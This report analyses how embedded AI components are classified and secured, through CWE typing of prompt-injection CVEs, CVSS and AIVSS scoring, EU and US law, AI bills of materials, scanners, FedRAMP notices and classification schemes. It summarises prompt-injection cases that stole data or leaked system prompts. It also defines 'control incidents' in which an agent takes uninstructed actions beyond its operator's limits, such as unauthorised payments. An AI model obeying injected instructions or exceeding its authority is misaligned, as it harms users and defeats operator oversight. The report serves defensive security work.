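MITRE could use "Overlaps" to explain how CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 relate. Even in the new format, an entry describes a weakness, not the product that has it. Two records typed CWE-1427, one for a joke generator and one for an agent that pays refunds, would look the same to anyone who didn't read their descriptions.

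### Did similar flaws get the same type?

The organisation that assigns a CVE number normally also chooses the flaw's type. Five records show how these organisations have treated prompt injection. Two are on CIRCL's page, and the other three are in the public database GCVE, on GCVE's page of the same name and in GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*.

| CVE | Product | What an attacker could do | Type |
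|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab, a code-hosting platform | Steal the contents of a private issue | CWE-1427 |
| CVE-2025-31363 | Mattermost, a workplace chat program | Steal data from a server the victim can reach | CWE-1426 |
| CVE-2026-46580 | Eclipse Theia, a coding tool | Change the agent's system prompt through files in a project | CWE-1427 |
| CVE-2026-123653 | DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI tool | Insert instructions through documents that the tool loads | CWE-1427 and CWE-349 |
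| CVE-2026-126767 | REMS, a monitoring product | Read the hidden system prompt | CWE-1427 |

The GitLab and Mattermost cases are the most alike. In both, an attacker used prompt injection to get data out of a workplace program, yet the types differ. Mattermost's choice is defensible because, according to its record, the plugin did not restrict which sites the model could contact, which is a missing check on output. But under CWE-1427, MITRE describes a similar flaw as a chain in which prompt injection leads to server-side request forgery (CWE-918), where an attacker makes a server fetch an address they chose. The chain is more informative than either type alone because it shows two places where a developer could stop the attack.

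The two coding cases are more consistent. According to GCVE, Theia automatically loaded prompt files from any project a user opened, so an attacker only had to share a malicious project. The Reasonix flaw is in a function that finds documents for the tool's memory. VulDB published the Reasonix record and added CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. CWE-349 could plausibly be the type that MITRE left unnamed in its advice on indirect injection, and it would also suit Theia.

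One of the three records on GCVE's page for the discouraged type is questionable. In CVE-2025-55074, Mattermost's Agents plugin failed to enforce permissions, so users could find out when others had read a channel. The description doesn't mention model output, and CWE-862 (missing authorisation) would fit much better. The flaw seems to have got an AI type because it was in an AI plugin.

vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* contains a stranger case, a flaw in a Johnson Controls tool that could load an attacker's file in place of the real one. No language model seems to be involved. The usual type for this flaw is CWE-427, so somebody may have typed an extra digit.

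Because of errors like these, counting records by type is a poor way to measure how common prompt injection is. CIRCL listed only 29 CVEs under CWE-1427 in mid-November 2026, compared with tens of thousands of CVEs overall that year. The true number of prompt injection flaws is probably much higher, because some are recorded under other types and many flaws in hosted services have no CVE.

### Working out the REMS score

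CVSS turns a few judgements about a flaw into a number. VulnCheck scored the REMS flaw under two versions of CVSS, of which version 3.1 has the simpler arithmetic.

| Metric | VulnCheck's choice | Value | Does the assessor have to guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 | No, users reach the chat over a network |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 | Yes, about how reliably the trick works |
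| Privileges required | Low | 0.62 | No, the attacker needs an ordinary account |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 | No, the attacker types the prompt directly |
| Scope | Unchanged | Selects the formula | Partly, about where the assistant's authority ends |
| Confidentiality | Low | 0.22 | Yes, about how sensitive the prompt is |
| Integrity | None | 0 | Partly, about what else an injection could change |
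| Availability | None | 0 | Partly, for the same reason |

The first four values give an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 2.84. With only one kind of harm and an unchanged scope, the impact is 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41. The sum is 4.25, which CVSS rounds up to 4.3, a medium score.

Changing one guess at a time moves the score a long way:

| Change to VulnCheck's choices | Score | Rating |
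|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | Medium |
| Attack complexity is high | 3.1 | Low |
| Scope is changed | 5.0 | Medium |
| Loss of confidentiality is high | 6.5 | Medium |
| Loss of confidentiality is none | 0.0 | None |

Low attack complexity means an attacker can expect repeatable success. The REMS record gives no success rate, and CVSS has no metric for one. If the attack worked once in 20 tries, an assessor could call the complexity high because most attempts fail, or low because an attacker can keep trying. Mattermost rated the complexity of its injection flaw as high without explaining why in the record. If a product calls a hosted model, a vendor's update to the model could also change the success rate while the published score stayed the same.

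The confidentiality rating depends on what was in the prompt. According to VulnCheck's record, the revealed instructions could help an attacker write further injections, which justifies a low rating. If OpsTree had followed MITRE's advice and kept nothing sensitive in the prompt, an assessor could argue that there was no loss of confidentiality, which would make the score zero. The high rating would be easier to defend if the prompt contained a password.

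The CVSS version can also change whether one flaw looks worse than another. Reasonix scores 6.3 under version 3.1, two points more than REMS, but both score 5.3 under version 4.0. A security team that sorted its work by the 4.0 score would therefore give the Reasonix flaw the same priority as the leak of a hidden prompt. VulDB rated all three kinds of harm from the Reasonix flaw as low, although the exploit linked from the record has "command-execution" in its file name. If an attacker can run commands on the user's machine, those ratings look too low.

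### OWASP's scoring proposal

OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that adds the properties of an agent to the CVSS score. The formula in version 0.5, a draft from 2025, is:

AIVSS = ((CVSS base score + agentic risk score) / 2) × threat multiplier

The agentic risk score is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tool use, memory and unpredictability. The assessor rates each factor 0, 0.5 or 1, so the total runs from 0 to 10. The threat multiplier, which is at most 1, reflects how far attackers have exploited the flaw.

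Suppose the ticketing company finds the same injection flaw, with a CVSS score of 5.3, in its reply drafter and its refund agent. If the drafter has an agentic risk score of 3 and the agent has one of 7, the results are 4.15 and 6.15 before the multiplier. The company would therefore fix the agent first, even though CVSS alone could rate the two features the same.

However, averaging gives a flaw a lower score than CVSS does whenever its agentic risk score is below its CVSS score. A critical flaw in the drafter with a CVSS score of 9.3 would score 6.15, the same as the medium flaw in the agent. Yet a stolen customer database is just as harmful when the component that leaked it is simple. The company could avoid this problem by reporting the two scores side by side.

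### Incidents in which the AI system is the source

CVE, CWE and CVSS all describe flaws that somebody might exploit, but an agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined an "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, this is an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. The AI system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

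"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so harm caused by prompt injection falls outside the definition. If the refund agent pays out $200 because of a hidden instruction in a customer's email, the company has an ordinary security incident. If the agent exceeds its authority without such an instruction, the company may have a control incident, provided the action is significant. The payment log would look identical in both cases, so the company would need the email, the prompt, any retrieved documents and a record of each tool call to tell them apart. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's incident workshop saw a conflict in keeping such records, because records that help investigators may also contain sensitive information.

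NIST may divide its revised incident guide, SP 800-61, along similar lines. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Responders often won't know the cause at first, so both parts would need the same first steps, such as stopping the agent and preserving its logs. NIST has set no deadline for either part.

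A control incident may never lead to a CVE record, because there may be no flaw in a particular version to record. The agencies ask organisations to voluntarily report such incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, with an account of what the agent did and why. Their advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but companies that only use agents can follow it too.

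## When does a product count as containing AI, and how would its owner know?

A company can investigate an incident in an AI component only if it knows the component exists. A rule may require someone to look for AI components, but its definition of AI can exclude the products in which they are hardest to see. Without such a rule, the company depends on what its suppliers disclose and what its scanners find. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants at a government meeting on software supply chains said that models were being deployed everywhere and that many users of the products didn't know.

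### The American exception for word processors

Lawmakers have no agreed definition of AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* notes. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) sorts the legal definitions into four families and finds that almost every existing or proposed law uses a version of one of them. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal for embedded AI.

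The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 governs how US federal agencies use AI. Its definition of an AI system covers software built mainly to develop or run AI, and software in which an AI capability is integrated into another system. That would include most embedded AI, but the act excludes common commercial products that have AI built into them, and gives word processors and map navigation as examples. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) repeats the definition and the exclusion in its 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, the companion memo on using AI, M-25-21, has the same exclusion.

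OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) was still based on both the act and M-25-21. An April 2026 draft bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) copied the exclusion, which may therefore spread to other laws.

The exclusion is sensible because nearly every phone, search box and mail program contains some machine learning, and an agency that had to assess them all would have less time to assess the system that screens benefit claims. When agencies decide whether a product is exempt, OMB has them consider whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI.

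Neither consideration depends on what the AI component can do. A word processor that corrects spelling satisfies both, and so does one whose assistant can read the user's mailbox and send messages. An agency could argue that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that EchoLeak affected, is an AI product in its own right, or that it is a feature of ordinary office software and therefore exempt.

Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) quotes M-25-21 as stating that "no system should be considered too simple" to count as AI. A small statistical model that an agency wrote to rank its own tickets would therefore count, even though a far more capable agent inside a popular commercial product might not.

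An exempt product still has to meet ordinary security rules, since the agency has to apply SP 800-53 to the system the product runs on. The agency can skip the extra questions about AI. Exempt products may still appear in agency reports, because OMB has agencies report consolidated information on certain widely used commercial AI. Such an entry could show that an agency uses an office assistant, but it probably wouldn't show that an update has let the assistant send mail.

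By contrast, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile counts any system that uses AI capabilities. A broad definition is easier to justify in a voluntary guide, because an organisation can decide that a spelling checker needs no further attention.

### What EU law requires of an ordinary product

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with some level of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The definition has no exception for common commercial products. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some very simple prediction systems, such as those that only forecast an average, whereas OMB doesn't exempt any system for being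 simple.

Being an AI system under the act triggers few security duties by itself. Article 15 requires only high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoning and evasion where appropriate. A system can become high-risk in two main ways. It may serve a purpose on the act's list, which covers fields such as employment and education, or it may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo outside assessment under EU product-safety law, as many medical devices must.

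An amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, has postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

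None of the ticketing program's three features is on the high-risk list. The priority predictor would be on it if an emergency call centre used it to rank calls, because the list includes classifying emergency calls. The refund agent isn't high-risk even though it can spend the company's money, because the act mainly protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A security team therefore can't use the high-risk category to decide which features need strong controls.

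Some transparency duties apply outside the high-risk category. The amendment did not defer the duty on providers of systems that interact directly with people, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. If the refund agent writes to customers itself, the provider must make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A priority score that customers never see does not require this notice.

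The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more ordinary software, because it applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software on the EU market that connects to a device or network, whether or not it contains AI. The act requires manufacturers to assess a product's security risks, deliver it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix new ones during a support period. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of the act's other requirements will apply from 11 December 2027.

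If the ticketing company sells its program for customers to install, the act covers the whole program, including all three AI features. A purely hosted version would generally fall outside the act. Remote processing counts as part of an installed product only if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer either built it or is responsible for its design. The rented language model behind the reply drafter probably doesn't meet that test, although the company would still have to consider the risks of connecting to it.

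Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the act's essential requirements is treated as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the required protection. The essential requirements are written for software in general, so protection of the AI component depends largely on the risk assessment. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals, that assessment should take account of AI-specific attacks such as poisoning. A manufacturer that overlooked them could declare conformity even though its model was unprotected.

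The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, published in early 2026, is more specific. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems under 13 principles, from design to disposal, and does not limit them to high-risk uses. One principle is that developers should document their data, models and prompts. The standard is voluntary. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI Act's harmonised standards, which provide a presumption of conformity. The ticketing company therefore has no legal duty to follow ETSI's standard, but it can adopt the requirements or write them into contracts.

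The table below assumes that a supplier sells the ticketing program widely, as software that customers install, in both the US and the EU.

| Feature | US act and OMB memos | NIST's draft profile | AI Act definition | AI Act, Article 15 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority predictor | Probably exempt | Counts as AI | Counts as AI, unless very simple | No duty | Covered |
| Reply drafter | Probably exempt | Counts as AI | Counts as AI | No duty | Covered, but probably not the vendor's model |
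| Refund agent | Probably exempt | Counts as AI | Counts as AI | No duty | Covered |

None of the columns separates the refund agent from the priority predictor by how much harm each could do. The American column would also change if a federal agency had built the same code for itself, because all three features would then count as AI.

### What an AI bill of materials records

Even a broad definition doesn't help a customer who can't see inside the product. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) notes that the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include one in their technical documentation. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models, datasets and related parts.

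Most producers use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes their core features as comparable. SPDX 3.0 has a separate profile for AI components and their relationships, according to *ES-Trace* (2026). A CycloneDX file can contain a model's name, version, licence and datasets, along with information from its model card, the publisher's description of the model and its limits.

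Official guidance on AI bills of materials appeared in May 2026, when the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of minimum elements. It groups them into seven clusters: metadata about the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The elements are voluntary. The ticketing company could fill in some of them like this:

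| Element | Priority predictor | Reply drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company's own version number | Whatever the vendor calls it |
| Model hash (a fingerprint of the weights) | The company can calculate it | Unknown |
| Dataset provenance | Past tickets and their priorities | Only what the vendor publishes |
| System data flow | From the ticket database to the queue | Customer emails go to the vendor, and drafts come back |
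| Security controls | Access rules for the training data | Input filters, and review by an employee |

The data flow entry is probably the most useful for a buyer, because it should include the programming interfaces of outside services. A customer who reads that the product sends emails to a model vendor knows that the button uses a language model, even without any information about the model's weights.

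The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding an element for how much the system decides or does on its own. It agreed that this could help an organisation judge the impact of a compromise, but left it out, partly because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways. This is a serious omission for embedded AI, because a bill of materials could list the same hosted model for the drafter and the refund agent without a field showing which of them can pay out money. The supplier could mention refunds under data flow, but isn't required to.

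CISA and its partner agencies published their general SBOM guidance two months later. They apply the same minimum elements to all software, including AI, and add none for models or datasets, although they acknowledge that extra information may be useful. They also allow an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code, which a supplier might reasonably take to include model weights and prompts. Yet CISA also wants customers to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the vulnerable component. If the supplier had left out a shipped model as data, a customer who relied on this would wrongly conclude that a vulnerability in the model didn't affect them.

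A model file can contain code as well as data. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) points out that some formats, including the common pickle format, can contain malicious code that runs when a program loads the file. Suppliers should list a model in such a format even under a strict reading of the exemption.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) confirms that a company using a hosted model can't get the fingerprint of its weights. The survey proposes that vendors instead issue a certificate tying the model's identifier to a specific version of the interface. The customer could check this certificate automatically, but would still have to trust the vendor about what runs behind the interface. If the service switches between several models, the certificate also wouldn't show which one had answered a particular request.

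Bills of materials also go out of date. CISA recommends a new one for every software release, but acknowledges that frequent changes to hosted software make this difficult. If the vendor replaces the drafter's model, the ticketing company hasn't released new software, so it has no reason to issue a new bill of materials.

#### Lists with most of the boxes empty

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much information an AI bill of materials contains when a program generates it from public records. They selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from the 2.9 million on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. OWASP's generator produced a CycloneDX file for each model and scored the file's completeness from 0 to 100.

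The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. Every file had the fields that CycloneDX requires, but only 39% named a dataset, 17% listed technical limitations and 10% included a safety assessment. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

The generator may be part of the problem. The fields for intended use and autonomy were empty in all 97,940 files. Many model cards on the site have a section on intended use, so the generator probably doesn't extract it. *ES-Trace* notes that studies of this kind rely on the generators' own measures of completeness. The score is therefore better evidence of what a company gets from the generator than of what publishers have written. It also describes models on their own, so a company that uses one still has to find out where in its products the model is.

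### What scanners find in code

A company with access to the source code can search it for AI components. Wang, Hou and colleagues (*AgentFlow*, 2026) compared four scanners that do this, including their own. They ran all four on 100 Python projects from GitHub, 20 for each of five popular frameworks for building agents. They chose the projects at random within size groups so that neither small examples nor large programs would dominate.

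| Scanner | Agents | Models | Prompts | Tools and other functions that agents can call | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drako | 141 | 201 | 275 | 194 | 971 |
| Trusera | None | 236 | None | None | 3,615 |
| Cisco | 17 | 90 | None | 4 | 141 |
| AgentFlow | 784 | 260 | 434 | 565 | 2,295 |

The scanners give very different results for the same code. AgentFlow lists 46 times as many agents as Cisco's scanner and about three times as many models. Trusera's list is the longest because it includes many ordinary software packages, but it contains no agents. A security team that chose the scanner with the longest list would choose Trusera, which misses the refund agent.

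How components are linked matters as much as which components are present. It is more useful to know that a language model can call a payment function than to know only that a program contains both. AgentFlow recorded 1,008 relationships between components, including 403 between an agent and something it can call. Cisco's scanner recorded 22, mostly between agents and models, and none of the other scanners linked an agent to a function.

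These counts don't show what share of the real components each scanner found, because Wang and colleagues give no independent total, and a longer list may contain false entries. The researchers also selected projects that use frameworks AgentFlow supports and contain constructs it recognises, which favours their own scanner. Every project was known to use an agent framework, so the study doesn't test the harder case of finding one small AI feature in a large conventional program.

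A separate check gives a better idea of what AgentFlow misses. AgentFlow searched 5,399 projects for paths by which untrusted text could reach a powerful function through a model, and reported such paths in 238. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of the reports by hand and judged 73 correct. They then inspected 100 agents that had powerful functions but that AgentFlow hadn't flagged, and found that it had missed a risk in nine, often because the developers had written their own code for connecting tools.

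Most of the 27 false alarms involved a real path that led to a function the researchers considered less dangerous. In 20 cases the model could only read files or query a database. That distinction is fair if the concern is damage to the system, but less convincing for confidentiality, since attacks like EchoLeak don't require the ability to change anything.

Other scanners are designed to describe components rather than find them. *AIGen* (2026) uses a language model to write bill of materials entries for machine-learning projects. In a trial on eight projects, its developers rated 59% of 124 fields as perfect and 32% as good. They had first added tracking software to each project's training scripts. A company can do this for its own priority predictor but not for a product it has bought.

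A company has to search elsewhere for agents that employees connect from outside the product. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector that searches company computers for unapproved agents, partly by looking for the configuration files that list an agent's tool servers. These files show that somebody has installed an agent even when it isn't running. But the detector reads only the files in the user's profile, so it misses servers that a developer has set up inside a single project.

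Such agents increasingly make changes rather than just read information. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which the share of usage going to tools that make changes rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### When a supplier adds AI to an approved product

Even a thorough check before purchase won't reveal AI that the supplier adds later. The contract and any rules that apply to the customer determine whether the supplier must announce the addition. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, has unusually detailed rules on this.

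Until recently, a provider had to ask the government's permission before making a significant change. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers could give notice instead. The current version, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), has been optional since July. It becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027 for services approved under FedRAMP's established Rev5 process, with a grace period until 1 June.

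The provider sorts each significant change into a category, which determines the notice it owes:

| Category | FedRAMP's examples | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, tuning performance settings | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days after finishing and again after verification |

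A change that would move the whole service into a different certification class requires a new assessment. In an emergency, the provider can make any other change first and send the notices afterwards.

An agency should usually hear about a new AI feature about six weeks before work on it starts. FedRAMP's earlier definition of the parties that a provider must notify always included any agency customer operating the service. The agency normally can't block the change, but it can switch the feature off, if the service allows it, or stop using the service. It also has to read the notices, which the provider may just post with its other certification documents, although most providers in the trial phase sent emails too.

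The system depends on how the provider classifies the change. If the supplier of the ticketing program trained the priority predictor on an agency's tickets, the change would be transformative, because FedRAMP gives training on federal data as an example of a transformative change. Adding the reply drafter would also be transformative if it sent emails to a new outside vendor. The refund agent is less clear. If it used the drafter's model and read the same tickets, a provider could argue that it affected no data in a new way and call the change adaptive. The agency could then learn of the agent as late as two weeks after it started paying refunds.

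That argument should fail, because FedRAMP also treats a change as transformative if it alters the service's risk profile. But the AI example concerns what happens to data, and a provider in a hurry may read only the example. FedRAMP can ask for the provider's record of the decision, but the provider doesn't have to send it out by default.

Small changes may not trigger any notice. Turning off a model's reasoning mode could look like routine performance tuning, but it made Grok 4.1 Fast easier to attack in Cisco's tests. FedRAMP's examples do not mention edits to a prompt.

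Private customers don't have even this much protection unless they negotiate it. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to reassess a product after a substantial modification, such as an update that changes its intended purpose, but reassessment doesn't give customers advance warning. A company could use FedRAMP's notice periods in its own contracts and require the longest one for any update that lets an AI component take a new kind of action.

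## By which properties do existing schemes sort AI components?

A contract can require early notice of any update that lets an AI component take a new kind of action, but the supplier and the customer must then agree on what counts as new. Several published schemes could give them a shared vocabulary. These schemes were designed to inform different decisions and sort components by different properties, so the same feature can look harmless in one and dangerous in another.

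### By role in the software

*Large Language Models as Software Components* (Weber, 2024) offers the most detailed vocabulary for language models inside other programs. Weber defines an "LLM component" as the software that builds a prompt for one task and handles the result. One application can contain several, and Weber classifies each separately. Excel Copilot, for example, has four types, which generate code for spreadsheet actions, suggest next steps, work out what the user wants, and explain formulas.

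Each component gets a value on 13 dimensions in five groups:

| Group | Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Interaction | The application calls the model by itself; the user gives single commands; the user holds a dialogue |
| Invocation | Frequency | Once per goal; repeatedly |
| Function | Logic | The output is only data; the output controls what the application does |
| Function | User interface | None; input; output; both |
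| Function | Stored data | None; read; write; both |
| Prompt | Instruction (the fixed part) | None; user; another model; program |
| Prompt | State (the part that depends on the situation) | None; user; another model; program |
| Prompt | Task (the request itself) | None; user; another model; program |
| Prompt | Check before the model runs | None; user; another model; program |
| Skills | Skills | Rewrite; create; converse; inform; reason; plan |
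| Output | Format | Free text; an item from a fixed set; code; a custom structure |
| Output | Revision | None; user; another model; program |
| Output | Consumer | User; another model; program; an engine that executes it |

A component can have several skills and output formats. On the other dimensions it gets one value, the predominant one if several fit.

Weber built the taxonomy from six applications with 11 components, then tested it on five more applications with 10 components. The sample includes a tool that turns English questions into database queries, a voice control system for phones and a planner for a factory. The dimensions didn't need to change for the second group, but Weber ran the test alone. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how Excel Copilot works, so Weber inferred its structure from a screen recording and a report on copilot developers' experiences. No component wrote to stored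 data or had its output checked by a second model, so those values had no examples.

Weber's taxonomy was meant to help researchers describe such applications and developers design them, and security was not its main purpose. It still clearly separates the ticketing program's reply drafter from its refund agent. The drafter produces data that a user revises and uses, while the agent's output controls what the program does and is checked only by the $200 limit in the payment code.

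The taxonomy is much weaker on where the text in a prompt comes from. The value "program" means that application code generates that part of the prompt, whoever wrote the words. A customer's email, one of the company's own help articles, and the email in the EchoLeak attack would probably all count as "program". The values for checks are just as coarse. The query tool's code to stop prompt injection and the phone system's code to remove personal names both get the value "program".

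The taxonomy also doesn't cover the priority predictor, which isn't a language model, or record who hosts the model. Weber discusses hosting in terms of privacy, cost and reliability, and suggests properties of the model as a possible extension of the taxonomy.

### By technology and use together

Engineers who build machinery, vehicles and industrial plant faced the problem of AI inside conventional systems through their work on functional safety. This field concerns the protective functions that keep equipment from hurting people, such as a circuit that stops a press when somebody opens the guard. Existing standards for these functions mostly don't deal with AI, and some forbid it. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore includes an example of a classification grid. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is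 an identical national edition.

An engineer uses the grid to decide whether the existing safety standards are enough for a particular use of AI. One axis is the usage level, from A1 to D. The other is the technology class:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover it only partly, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
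- Class III: existing standards don't cover it, and nobody knows of additional methods that would be enough.

| Level | How the system uses AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions (for example, diagnostics) | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
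| B1 | Only while developing the system, for a function that can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Only while developing the system, for a function that can't make automated decisions | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
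| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it can't affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The additional requirements differ by level even where the table's wording is the same. At levels A1 to C, the model must finish learning before the system goes into use. It may continue learning during operation only at level D.

Level D is the most interesting row for software security. It allows a model that nobody knows how to verify, because a barrier such as a sandbox keeps the model away from anything that matters for safety. The engineer can verify the barrier with ordinary methods and doesn't have to verify the model.

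The grid also works for the refund agent if the company treats the $200 limit as the protective function. If the limit is only in the prompt, enforcement depends on the model, which corresponds to level A1. If the limit is in the payment code, the agent is at level C or D. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to step in, and a hijacked agent would do that. Machinery designers care about this frequency because a protective device may fail on any given occasion, but a correctly written limit works every time, so level D is defensible. The same model can therefore be at different levels depending on where the developer puts the limit.

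TR 5469 also allows elements of one component to belong to different classes. The software libraries beneath a neural network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely Class II or III. This distinction helps the ticketing company, which can review its payment code line by line but not a rented model.

The grid's levels don't transfer well to confidentiality. TR 5469 defines harm as physical injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Leaking mail causes none of these in the ordinary sense and affects no safety function, so Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, would have been at level D, the least demanding, when EchoLeak worked against it. A security team could borrow the grid's structure but would have to replace the safety function with whatever it wants to protect.

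ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is in preparation. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 provides requirements, whereas TR 5469 only describes properties and methods. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the document discusses in general terms how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The security material should make TS 22440 more relevant to ordinary software than TR 5469, although the subject is still safety.

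### By who controls the model

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes two schemes for its customers. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts uses of generative AI by how much of the model and its data the organisation owns:

| Scope | What the organisation does | AWS's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses a public AI service | An employee asks a chatbot for marketing ideas |
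| 2 | Uses a business application with AI features inside | A scheduling program drafts meeting agendas |
| 3 | Builds an application on somebody else's model | A support chatbot uses a hosted model and the company's own documents |
| 4 | Fine-tunes somebody else's model with its own data | A model learns medical terms to summarise patient records |
| 5 | Trains a model from scratch | A company trains a model to produce video and licenses it to media firms |

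The scope helps a company decide what to focus on in five areas: governance, legal matters, risk management, controls and resilience. According to AWS, the company controls only its own data in Scopes 1 and 2, so the advice is mostly about contracts and understanding how the provider manages risk. From Scope 3 upwards, the company itself should model threats such as prompt injection.

Scope 2 is one of the few classes in any scheme that directly describes embedded AI. It fits a "summarise" button added in an update, and it correctly implies that the customer should start with the contract. But the scope depends on which organisation is classifying the feature. The reply drafter is in Scope 3 for the company that wrote the ticketing program and in Scope 2 for a business that buys it. This is a reasonable way to divide up work, since the two companies can do different things, but they can't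 exchange a scope number as a description of the drafter.

The matrix is worse at showing how dangerous a feature is. The drafter and the refund agent are both in Scope 3 if they use the same rented model. Prompt injection also affects both Scope 2 and Scope 3. EchoLeak, for example, threatened the mail of Copilot's customers, who were in Scope 2.

#### Agency and autonomy

AWS deals with agents in a second matrix, which it published in November 2025. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* separates two properties that people often confuse. Agency is the range of actions that a system may take, and autonomy is how far it can act without a person's involvement. AWS illustrates the four scopes with an agent that arranges meetings:

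| Scope | What the calendar agent does | Agency | Autonomy | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds free times, and a person books the meeting | None | None | Read-only permissions, fixed workflow |
| 2 | Suggests a time and sends the invitation after a person approves | Limited | Limited | Verified approvers, a record of each approval |
| 3 | Books the best time once a person has asked for a meeting | High | High | The agent's own identity, a log of its actions and reasoning |
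| 4 | Reads in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet, and books a time unprompted | Full | Full | Continuous monitoring, automatic containment |

Unlike the first matrix, this one connects a component's powers to particular controls. The full version lists controls for each scope under six headings, including identity, memory and logging. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a shorter summary, links identity management to the confused deputy problem. AWS recommends placing fixed controls outside the agent, where manipulating the model can't bypass them, and suggests using the matrix to decide how strict they should be.

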